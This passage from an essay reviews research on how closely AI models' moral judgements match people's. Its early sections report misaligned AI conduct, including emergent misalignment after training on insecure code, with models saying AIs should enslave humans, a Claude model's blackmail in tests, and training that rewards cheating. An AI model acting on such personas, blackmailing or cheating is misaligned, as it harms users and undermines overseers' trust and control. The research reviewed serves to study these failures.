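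Lindsey was describing what moral training often does, which is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues. They tried many variants of their data to find the ones that worked best, so their successes show what such training can achieve. They also warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

### When bad training spreads

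The effects of bad training can spread much further than its designers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned ethics or the future of humanity, but afterwards the model's answers sometimes included dangerous advice or the claim that AIs should enslave humans. About 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

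The researchers then changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on the same code no longer produced broad misbehaviour, so the apparent intention behind the code must have mattered. This fits the idea of a mixture of characters, because an honest assistant would write flawed code for a teacher but would not secretly give it to a customer. Training a model to deceive customers makes dishonest characters more likely, and these characters have other vices too.

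Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found more direct evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to identify a feature linked to morally bad characters that became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening this feature in a normal model produced similar misbehaviour, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced the misbehaviour. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the misalignment.

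Models therefore seem to learn that moral traits go together, much as people do when they catch a colleague lying and then distrust him with money. This can help with prediction, because a model's behaviour in one area is then evidence of how it will behave in others. But the link is loose, since only about 20 per cent of the answers from Betley's model to the selected questions were misaligned. The link may also be stronger in fiction than among real people, many of whom cheat on their taxes but are good to their children.

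Linked traits also make a model's character easier to damage by accident. A developer who unintentionally rewards one kind of dishonesty may get several others too. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether unintended incentives in its training had caused Claude's blackmail, but concluded that gaps in the safety training were a better explanation.

### Knowing and caring

Since language models know so much about human morality, some people think earlier writers on AI exaggerated the difficulty of giving a machine human values. The dispute is mostly about what those writers meant, but it also affects how to read premise 4.

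Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an Outcome Pump, a device that makes any outcome its user specifies more likely. A user in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, tells the device to increase the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The user could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. Every correction leaves out something else the user cares about, and Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

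Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made this problem look easier. He distinguished three things that a developer might want:

1. an AI that understands human values
2. a usable way of telling good outcomes from bad ones, about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement
3. an AI that tries to bring about the good ones.

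Barnett agreed that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had always expected a very intelligent machine to understand human values. But he thought they had expected it to be hard to build a system that would reliably tell people whether an outcome was good, as well as to make an AI care about human values. GPT-4 came close to being such a system, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing.

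As evidence, Barnett cited a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares, also of the institute, called a scene from *Fantasia* a fairly realistic depiction of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 generally did what people intended, not just what they literally said. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

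According to Barnett's summary, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that the hard part had always been making an AI care about human values. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying that it was about how much information human values contain. He wrote that this matters for what developers would have to get a superintelligence to want, not for what it could understand or predict. Bensinger had argued in 2013 that a machine might understand its makers' values perfectly and still pursue the flawed goal they had originally given it. He later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early.

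The institute's own technical agenda has a good example of how people can understand the process that shaped them without wanting to serve its purpose. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

Barnett seems to be right about the second item on his list, at least for ordinary cases. The Outcome Pump has no information about mothers beyond a photograph, whereas a language model will point out that the explosion would kill the mother. But a system that can make this judgement may not act on it. Claude Sonnet 4 could write excellent advice about ethical dilemmas but did not consistently follow it, so researchers used the advice to train the same model not to blackmail.

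When people debate whether a model "cares", both sides mostly mean what it pursues, which people can observe, rather than what it feels. Many current models pursue roughly what their developers intended most of the time. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most were pretty well aligned. If he had to choose, he would probably pick the values Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection over those an average person would reach, but he remained very worried about future systems. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

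Premise 4 is therefore largely false as a claim that training fails to give AI systems a working knowledge of human moral intuitions, but it remains plausible as a claim that training does not reliably make them act on that knowledge. An observer who predicts a model's behaviour by asking what a decent person would do may do well in the kinds of situation that its training covered and badly elsewhere, and will often not know whether training covered a given situation.

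### Learning morality as a child

Children also depend on language to learn morality. Leon Li and Michael Tomasello argued in 2021 that people use language to establish, maintain and change moral norms. A child might hear 100 million words by the age of ten, but Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 100,000 times as much language, about 15 trillion words and parts of words.

Children have much else to learn from. A boy who bites his sister sees her cry and has nobody to play with for the rest of the afternoon. He cares what his parents think of him long before he can explain why biting is wrong. By nursery age, children separate morality from convention to some extent. In 1981, Judith Smetana found that they were more likely to say hitting would be wrong even if there were no rule against it than to say the same about sitting in the wrong place.

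Parents' praise and disapproval work a little like ratings in post-training, and both can teach a learner to please whoever is judging. Explanations also seem to help children, as they helped Claude. In the 1960s, Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found that children whose parents explained how a misdeed had hurt someone tended to be more morally mature than children whose parents relied on threats and punishment. This was a correlation, and parents may explain more to children who are already considerate because those children are easier to reason with.

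The biggest difference may be the role of emotion. Damasio's patients, who suffered brain damage as adults, made bad decisions but still knew right from wrong. In 1999 Damasio, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were sixteen months old. Both had grown up in stable homes, yet they lied and stole without apparent remorse and reasoned poorly about moral problems. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that children may need normal emotional reactions to learn what other people consider wrong.

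Language models acquired moral knowledge without a childhood, so emotional development cannot be the only way to get it. This makes moral knowledge weaker evidence of good character in a model than in a person. Someone who talks perceptively about cruelty has usually learned about it partly by feeling sorry for its victims, and those feelings also restrain them from being cruel. A model can learn to talk about cruelty just as perceptively from text alone, so its developers have to check separately whether anything restrains it.

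## How closely the moral judgements of AI systems match those of people

Researchers usually test how closely language models' moral judgements match people's by giving both the same short scenarios and comparing the answers. Some studies report almost perfect agreement and others report large gaps. The results often differ because the studies measured agreement in different ways or compared the models with different groups of people.

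### Correlation, error and spread

Suppose people rate four acts on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), and their average ratings are −2, −1, 1 and 2. A model rates the same acts −4, −2, 2 and 4. Most researchers would first calculate the correlation,

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

where h is people's average rating of an act, m is the model's rating, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages over all the acts. Here both averages are 0. The top of the fraction is 8 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 20 and the bottom is √(10 × 40) = 20, so r is exactly 1. Yet the model never gives the same rating as people, and it is off by 1.5 points on average. A high correlation means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together, even if they are far apart.

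Neither the correlation nor the average error takes account of disagreement among people. If 60 out of 100 people approve of an act and 40 condemn it, a model that approves every time agrees with the majority but doesn't reproduce the disagreement. Researchers also have to compare the spread of the answers to detect this.

### Ratings of everyday acts

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared how GPT-3.5 and people rated 464 scenarios from psychology experiments, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The correlation was 0.95, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025).

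In a 2025 article in *Scientific Reports*, Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared 940 people's ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with predictions from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. The correlations were again almost perfect. But according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the predictions differed clearly from people's ratings in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

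Across the 60 situations, one model gave only nine different scores and the other gave 16, while people's average ratings took 57 different values. This is partly because an average over hundreds of people can fall almost anywhere on the scale, whereas a single answer is usually a round number. Still, the models gave identical scores to situations that people considered very different.

Both models are now old. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, tested somewhat newer ones on 144 scenarios. They compared the models' ratings with those of 727 people who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Correlations ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. The researchers had written half of the scenarios themselves, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Correlations on these were still between 0.89 and 0.95, which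 suggests that the models were not simply remembering published results.

GPT-5 had the highest correlation but not the smallest error. Its typical error was about 1 point on the scale from −4 to 4, compared with about 0.75 for the Chinese model Qwen3-32B. Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split their human sample in half at random. The two halves differed by 0.23 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant every time. Finding many situations with statistically significant differences between a model and people may therefore mean little unless the differences are large. GPT-5's errors were considerably larger than the differences between the halves.

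*Value Entanglement* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between GPT-5.4's moral ratings and people's on another test. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small and much older model, reached 0.97 on the same test, so the measure can hardly distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one. When a test includes both rescues and assaults, anyone who can tell them apart will get a high correlation. Models clearly can, so people who expect a model to condemn an assault will seldom be wrong.

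### The same verdict with different motives

A model may also agree with people about whether someone acted well but not about why they did it. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a physician who knows of fraudulent billing. In different versions, the physician keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. For an earlier study, 125 people had judged the story as a recent event in their own team, and another 742 had judged it as something they had heard about afterwards. Wu and Dreher had five models answer as simulated people with ages, genders and backgrounds similar to the participants'.

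The models and both groups of people rated the physician's moral character and four possible motives on a six-point scale. The models' average character ratings correlated with the smaller group's at 0.90 to 0.95 and with the larger group's at 0.75 to 0.94. These correlations are weak evidence because each rests on only four averages, one for each thing the physician might do. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the physician who kept quiet (4.09) almost the same as the one who went to the newspaper (4.08).

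The ratings of motives differed much more. The table shows how much each rating changes, for the smaller group and for the models, when the physician reports the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
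| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought a physician who reported the fraud was doing their duty, but no more eager to help others than one who kept quiet, and a little more likely to be hostile to a colleague. All five models rated the physician who reported it as more eager to help. People who suspected hostility also thought less of the physician's character, but this link was weaker in four of the models.

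Wu and Dreher point out that rescaling the models' answers cannot alone remove these differences. However, the models gave the top score very often, which can make links between ratings look weaker than they are. All five models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have since been superseded. If newer ones have the same tendency, someone who correctly expects a model to approve of whistleblowers might still be surprised by how little suspicion it shows towards a whistleblower with a grudge.

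Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked for reasons as well as verdicts on 500 short cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88 to 89 per cent of the cases. In one case, a driver says he does not have to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to whether he should pay, while every model called it morally wrong. The models seem to have responded to the theft rather than the question about the toll.

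The annotators also mentioned broken promises more often than the models did, while the models tended to mention disrespect instead. In a few cases the verdicts differed too. In one, a man thinks he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the annotators found this reasonable, but the three leading models did not, perhaps because the customer had never agreed to it.

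The annotators often disagreed with each other about reasons, though. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of reasons they shared by the total number of different reasons in both. If one person mentions harm and disrespect and another mentions harm and dishonesty, the overlap is 1/3. For everyday wrongs, the annotators had an average overlap of 0.42 with one another and 0.35 with the models, so the models differed from people only slightly more than people differed among themselves. The three leading models were more similar to each other than the annotators were, with an overlap of 0.69. There were only five annotators, with a broadly Central European background, and a wider group would probably have disagreed more.

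### A preference for inaction

Models differ from people more consistently when breaking a moral rule would do some good. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. When an action would bring benefits but break a moral rule, the models usually recommended doing nothing. People also tend to favour inaction (PsyPost, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*), but less strongly than the models did.

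A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". Such a model might answer "no" when someone asks whether to report a colleague, and "no" again when they ask whether to keep quiet. The people did not show this bias. Both biases also appeared in a third study, which compared models with 491 people on everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was probably the source of both biases. If so, the biases result from choices that later developers could make differently. An early version of the article, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, all long superseded.

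The habit of answering "no" may have little to do with morality. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same habit in answers to other kinds of survey questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated possible causes by varying the question's wording and the order and labels of the answers. Ten newer models gave about 1.35 million answers to questions about 20 dilemmas. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without reasoning first, it strongly favoured the word "no" and somewhat favoured whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias on the usual test, but it favoured the affirmative verdict even when the answers were labelled A and B.

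When Huang let the models answer in their own words, their decisions mostly agreed with their ratings on numerical scales. The models therefore seem to judge these dilemmas fairly consistently, but yes-or-no questions can distort their judgements. This is a reason to distrust small differences between models and people in any study that relied on such questions.

The preference for inaction is harder to attribute to wording. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, averaged over different wordings and orders and still found that 19 of 22 models usually kept to the moral rule. In one dilemma, this means refusing to kill the leader of a gang of kidnappers, even though killing the leader is the only way to save the gang's hostages. For most developers, newer models kept to the rules more firmly than older ones.

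Sauter and Schirmer also changed details that often sway people: they spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. These changes made nearly all the models more likely to favour breaking the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, replacing strangers with family had the largest effect, at 12 points, and spelling out the benefits had the smallest, at 8. For most of the models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as they did.

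The exact figures are uncertain because they come from so few people and dilemmas, but they suggest one way people could mispredict a model's verdict. Someone who would smuggle medicine for their own child, but not for a stranger, may wrongly expect the relationship to affect the model's verdict as much as it affects their own.

### Disputes that divide people

The moral problems people bring to AI systems are messier than hostage and trolley dilemmas. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, a user with two children can afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but does not want to. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post so that models would be less likely to recognise it or side with its author. They then asked ten models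 to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, and compared how often the models and people found the behaviour acceptable.

The average gap between these shares was 25 percentage points for the best models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini. The gap was small where nearly all the commenters agreed and rose to about 34 points where they were almost evenly divided.

Some of this gap is to be expected. If people split 50 to 50 and a model gives the same answer every time, the gap is 50 points, even though half of the people agree with the model. Any individual who answered the question forty times would produce a similar gap. The result shows that repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for a survey of people, but it does not show that the model's judgements fall outside the range of human ones.

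Models may also contain more information about human disagreement than their repeated answers show. Dillion and colleagues compared several ways of using a model to estimate the spread of people's ratings. Asking the model the same question 500 times was among the worst. Asking it directly for the spread, or for the share of people who would choose each rating, usually worked better. Similarly, a person with a firm view on abortion can have a good idea of how many others disagree.

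When giving reasons for their judgements in Russo's study, people and models both mentioned autonomy more than any other value, and they shared nine of their ten most common values. But the top ten made up 82 per cent of the models' mentions and only 35 per cent of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. People more often raised considerations such as convenience, communication and the welfare of children. The people in the study were Reddit users who had chosen to comment, and a large group of them will naturally raise more considerations than a few models.

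### Harmless taboos

People sometimes hold firmly to a moral judgement they cannot explain, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. For example, most people condemn a family that eats its dog after a car has killed it, and many maintain that it is wrong even when they cannot say who was harmed. Such cases are a useful test for language models because the judgements seem to depend heavily on disgust, which models may not feel.

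*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 condemned acts of this kind in much the same pattern as people, but were slightly more lenient and less inclined to want to prevent them. As with people, the models' ratings of how wrong an act was depended on how bothersome they rated it, not on how harmful. Evidently a model can learn even these judgements from text. Someone who assumed that an AI would judge taboos only by their consequences would have predicted these verdicts badly.

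GPT-5 often gave users practical help with acts it had condemned, although it always refused in a comparison case where the user had openly malicious intentions. The researchers regard the help as a failure to act on moral judgement. Alternatively, GPT-5 may have treated the acts as wrong but none of its business, as a librarian might when lending a book on a hobby they find revolting. Under either interpretation, its judgement of an act was a poor predictor of whether it would help.

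### Estimating the values of other countries

Most of the people in these comparisons were American, European or active on English-language websites. In *Moral stereotyping in large language models* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Aliah Zewail and colleagues used answers to the newer, six-part moral foundations questionnaire from a much broader group of 90,802 people in 48 countries. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer, Dolan reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026).

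The models overestimated how strongly people held moral values in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated this in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. In most countries the models underestimated concern for equality and purity. The researchers then surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries and questioned the models, using local languages for both, but the models still underestimated non-Western values. They also did so on a questionnaire that covered 63 countries and was based on the theory of morality as cooperation.

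This study tested the models' estimates of other people's moral views, not the models' own moral judgements. A model could be wrong about what Moroccans value and still make many of the same judgements they do. The OpenAI models in the study are also old, though models from Meta and Google showed similar problems. Because the participants answered online, they may have been more educated and more connected to the wider world than others in their countries.

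Dillion and colleagues had better samples for a narrower topic, using a 2022 survey of family values in 32 countries. The survey aims for at least 1,000 people per country, chosen to represent the adult population. At the level of single countries, predicted and actual averages correlated at 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B. Both are far below the 0.97 correlation for American ratings of short scenarios, partly because people's views on family life differ less than their views on rescue and assault.

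Models may well have Western biases in general, but whether a country is Western is not enough to predict how accurate a model will be for it. GPT-4.1 was most accurate for the United States, yet Denmark, France and Greece were among the countries for which it was least accurate. Llama was most accurate for a group of countries that included India and South Africa.

Llama was much worse at predicting individuals' answers. The researchers gave it the sex, age, country, education, employment and religion of thousands of participants, and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. Its guesses correlated with their answers at only 0.28.

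### Whether larger models judge more like people

If AI systems came to judge more like people as they got larger, human intuition would become a better guide to their moral judgements. Two lines of research seem to give conflicting results on whether larger systems do judge more like people.

One uses the self-driving car dilemmas from the Moral Machine. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave thousands of such dilemmas to each of 52 models. They measured the same nine preferences as the original experiment and calculated the distance between a model and people as

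D = √(Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²)

where mᵢ is the strength of one of the model's preferences and hᵢ is the strength of the same preference in people. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. The distance was 0.7 to 0.8 for Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and mostly 1.2 to 1.6 for small ones.

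Based on the human figures that bin Ahmad and Takemoto give, a model that chose at random would be at a distance of between 1.1 and 1.2 from human preferences. Several small models were further away than that, and some even preferred pets to humans. GPT-4 was among the closest, at 0.6 to 0.8. Much of its remaining distance came from having the same preferences as people but more strongly. People were 60 percentage points more likely to spare humans than pets, while for GPT-4 the difference was more than 90 points.

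Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 model versions with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. The distance between the models' judgements and people's was roughly proportional to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large would be about 21 per cent closer to people. Size accounted for about half of the variation in distance. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

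Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite. He had 21 models rate the wrongness of 116 acts, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Most models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. For almost every developer, the ratings of the larger and more capable models differed more from people's.

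| | Moral Machine studies | Kirgis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose whom a car should spare | Rate how wrong one act is |
| Main considerations | Number of lives, age, species, sex, status, obeying traffic signals | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity, liberty |
| People | Online volunteers from around the world, mostly in Western countries | A representative sample of Americans from a 2015 study |
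| Models | 52 and 75 versions, including many very small ones | 21, mostly large commercial models |

Both findings can be right, because the car dilemmas do not involve loyalty, and obeying traffic signals is the closest they come to respect for authority. A model can therefore learn to favour human lives over pets, as people do, while its judgements about loyalty move away from theirs. The volunteers on the website may also have cared less about loyalty and authority than Americans in general, though neither study tested this.

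The range of models tested matters too. Models may acquire preferences that nearly everyone shares as they grow from one billion to seventy billion parameters, and Kirgis tested hardly any models weak enough to lack them. Among large commercial models, bin Ahmad and Takemoto also found that newer versions were not reliably closer to people. GPT-4o, for example, was further from people than GPT-4, at 0.9 to 1.0. Takemoto's later study found no benefit from a more recent release date after accounting for size, though nearly all of its models came out within two years of each other.

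The trend with size might also come partly from the format of the questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers to moral dilemmas. They concluded that earlier findings from such tests did not hold up. If labels sway small models more easily, larger models could match people's judgements more closely simply because their answers depend more on the dilemma itself.

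Kirgis could not tell why the more capable models diverged from people, and he had only one human sample to compare them with. One possible reason, he suggested, is that developers deliberately train models to be honest, and honesty often conflicts with loyalty. This would fit the finding that models nearly always judge it right to report a crime, even one committed by a relative. If Kirgis is right, an employee who counts on an AI system to tolerate small cover-ups, as the office does, may be making a mistake that becomes more serious as the systems improve.

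## Whether matching judgements show moral competence or imitation

A model that condemns the same acts as most people may be responding to the facts that make those acts wrong, or it may be repeating what people usually write about acts that sound similar. Either way, it would agree closely with human ratings of everyday acts. The difference would show in cases that sound familiar but are morally unusual. Someone who relied on past agreement to predict the model's judgements in those cases could be badly wrong.

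### Performance and competence

In a February 2026 article in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed ways to distinguish moral competence from moral performance in AI systems. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one author's university, they define moral performance as producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They adapted the terms from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished what speakers know about their language from how they use it on a particular occasion.

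The main obstacle is what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites experiments in which models justified their answers without mentioning a bias that had swayed them. It adds that researchers can trace some causes inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on the morally relevant facts.

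*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares moral judgement with mathematics. Nobody would call a system good at mathematics because it perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions, since it would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

The distinction between competence and imitation matters for prediction because imitation may fail in situations with few examples to imitate. Most people disapprove of lying to a spouse but excuse a lie that hides a surprise party. A model could learn this exception from stories about surprise parties. If it had also learned why the lie is harmless, it should excuse a similar lie in a situation nobody has written about. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is therefore likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well across many uses.

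They recommend testing models on new cases designed to mislead an imitator. In one example, artificial insemination makes a father his child's half-brother as well. A model that relied on resemblance to familiar cases might condemn this as incest. They also suggest varying both morally relevant details and irrelevant ones, such as whether a lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Joshua May, one of the authors, does not believe that current AI systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

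### Picking out the facts that matter

Most moral test cases pick out the morally relevant facts for the model. If a story says that a man "stole" from his mother, the verb marks the act as wrong, and the writer has probably left out irrelevant details such as the weather. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations in *Beyond Verdicts* for relying on such carefully prepared scenarios.

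In 2025, Kilov and colleagues measured how much this helps. Six models and a group of ordinary people analysed 12 published cases. Another 590 people compared the analyses in pairs and judged which was better at each of five tasks, including identifying the relevant facts, weighing them and noticing what information was missing. No model did significantly worse than the ordinary people at any task, and GPT-4o did better at four.

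The researchers then wrote 12 new cases without morally loaded words and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three of the models did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant facts, and two of these also did worse at weighing them. The models still did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching a clear conclusion.

The differences were modest. The analysis gave each model a score β for each task, with ordinary people at 0, so that the chance of a judge preferring the model to a person was

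P = 1/(1 + e^(−β))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest at identifying relevant facts in the new cases. Its score of −0.35 means that judges would prefer it about 41 per cent of the time. In the published cases it scored 0.14, or about 53 per cent.

The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers had selected the best of several human answers to each case. The published cases may have been in the models' training data, so the irrelevant facts may not have been the only difference between the experiments. The judges did not rate professional philosophers significantly above ordinary people on any task. Philosophical training may add little to moral skill, or judges' preferences may be a poor measure of it.

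Some of the same researchers reached a more favourable conclusion a year later. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 cases, with and without distractions. The distractions were a short emotional or neutral story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated earlier conversation. Each model listed the morally relevant features of every version. A program then scored how similar the lists were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score.

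When the main models listed a case's features with and without distractions, the two lists had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. Lists for unrelated cases averaged only 0.57 to 0.69. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fell to about the level of unrelated cases under several distractions, so the measure can detect failure. Distractions often changed how many features the main models listed, but apparently not what the lists were about.

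The lower similarity between unrelated cases suggests that these models did not appear stable merely by listing the same vague features for every case. However, the researchers did not check whether the features were the right ones, and they acknowledge that the changes in number might reflect moral differences too subtle for their measure.

The two studies are compatible. The newer models had time to reason at length, and the second study tested whether their answers stayed the same, not whether they were as good as a person's. Together, they suggest that irrelevant detail is now a smaller problem than it was for the models of 2025.

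### The dispute over MoReBench

Another disagreement concerns MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote criteria that a good analysis should meet, such as identifying everyone the decision would affect. Strong models' analyses scored only about 60 to 75 per cent.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) objected that the philosophers had listed criteria while the models had answered dilemmas. A list of criteria is meant to be thorough, but a good answer follows a line of argument and need not mention every consideration. They therefore asked models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas and used an automatic judge to check how much of the philosophers' lists the models had covered.

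| Model | Score for the model's own analysis (%) | Coverage of the philosophers' criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The models also listed many considerations that the philosophers had left out. Even in 100 dilemmas chosen because the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most unique points, the models had more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers. Many of the models' unique points were about how to reason well, such as separating facts from assumptions, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers would not count these as moral considerations.

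Under MoReBench's instructions, each criterion should describe something most good answers would include. With the help of two models, Zhu and Lazar then judged that 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria were too narrow and rewrote them. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The increase shows that the original scores depended heavily on how the philosophers had phrased their criteria. It does not on its own show that the models reason well, because any answer will score higher against looser criteria. Nobody had given the open-ended task to people, so a score of 70 per cent might be better or worse than a philosopher's.

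The coverage results are good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a dilemma, but weaker evidence of moral competence, because Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, did almost as well as the leading ones. Perhaps this knowledge is easy to learn from text, or any long list of sensible considerations would cover most of what a philosopher wrote. Researchers could test the second explanation by comparing each model's list with the philosophers' criteria for a different dilemma. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

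### Whether moral choices form a ranking

Weighing considerations is harder to test than listing them, but it should produce a pattern in a model's choices. Suppose a military planner has three possible targets. Attacking A would force civilians to watch soldiers die, attacking B would destroy an ally's tanks, and attacking C would destroy a religious site. A model rates A as worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A.

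If a model calls A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no scale of wrongness fits its answers. Choices that avoid such circles are called transitive. An observer who knew the model's first two answers would wrongly expect it to call A worse than C.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, on seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. A typical question was whether it is worse to throw rocks at cows or to copy a classmate's exam answers. The researchers compared every kind of wrong with every other, making 21 pairs, and presented each pair in both orders. They did this with six sets of acts, from the most serious to the mildest, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

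The researchers read the probability that a model gave to each answer directly from its output. A set of choices fitted a weak ranking if the model gave at least a 50 per cent probability to the worse-ranked act in every pair, and a firm ranking if it always gave at least 90 per cent. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a weak ranking and only 8 fitted a firm one. Six of those 8 came from GPT-5.2.

This is much more order than chance would produce. If a model chose at random in each pair, there would be 2²¹ = 2,097,152 equally likely patterns of choices. Seven items can be ranked in only 7! = 5,040 ways, so about one pattern in 416 would form a ranking. But a consistent ranking doesn't have to come from moral judgement. If the questions always listed the seven kinds of wrong in the same order, a model that always chose the first act would produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the order would reverse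 the ranking.

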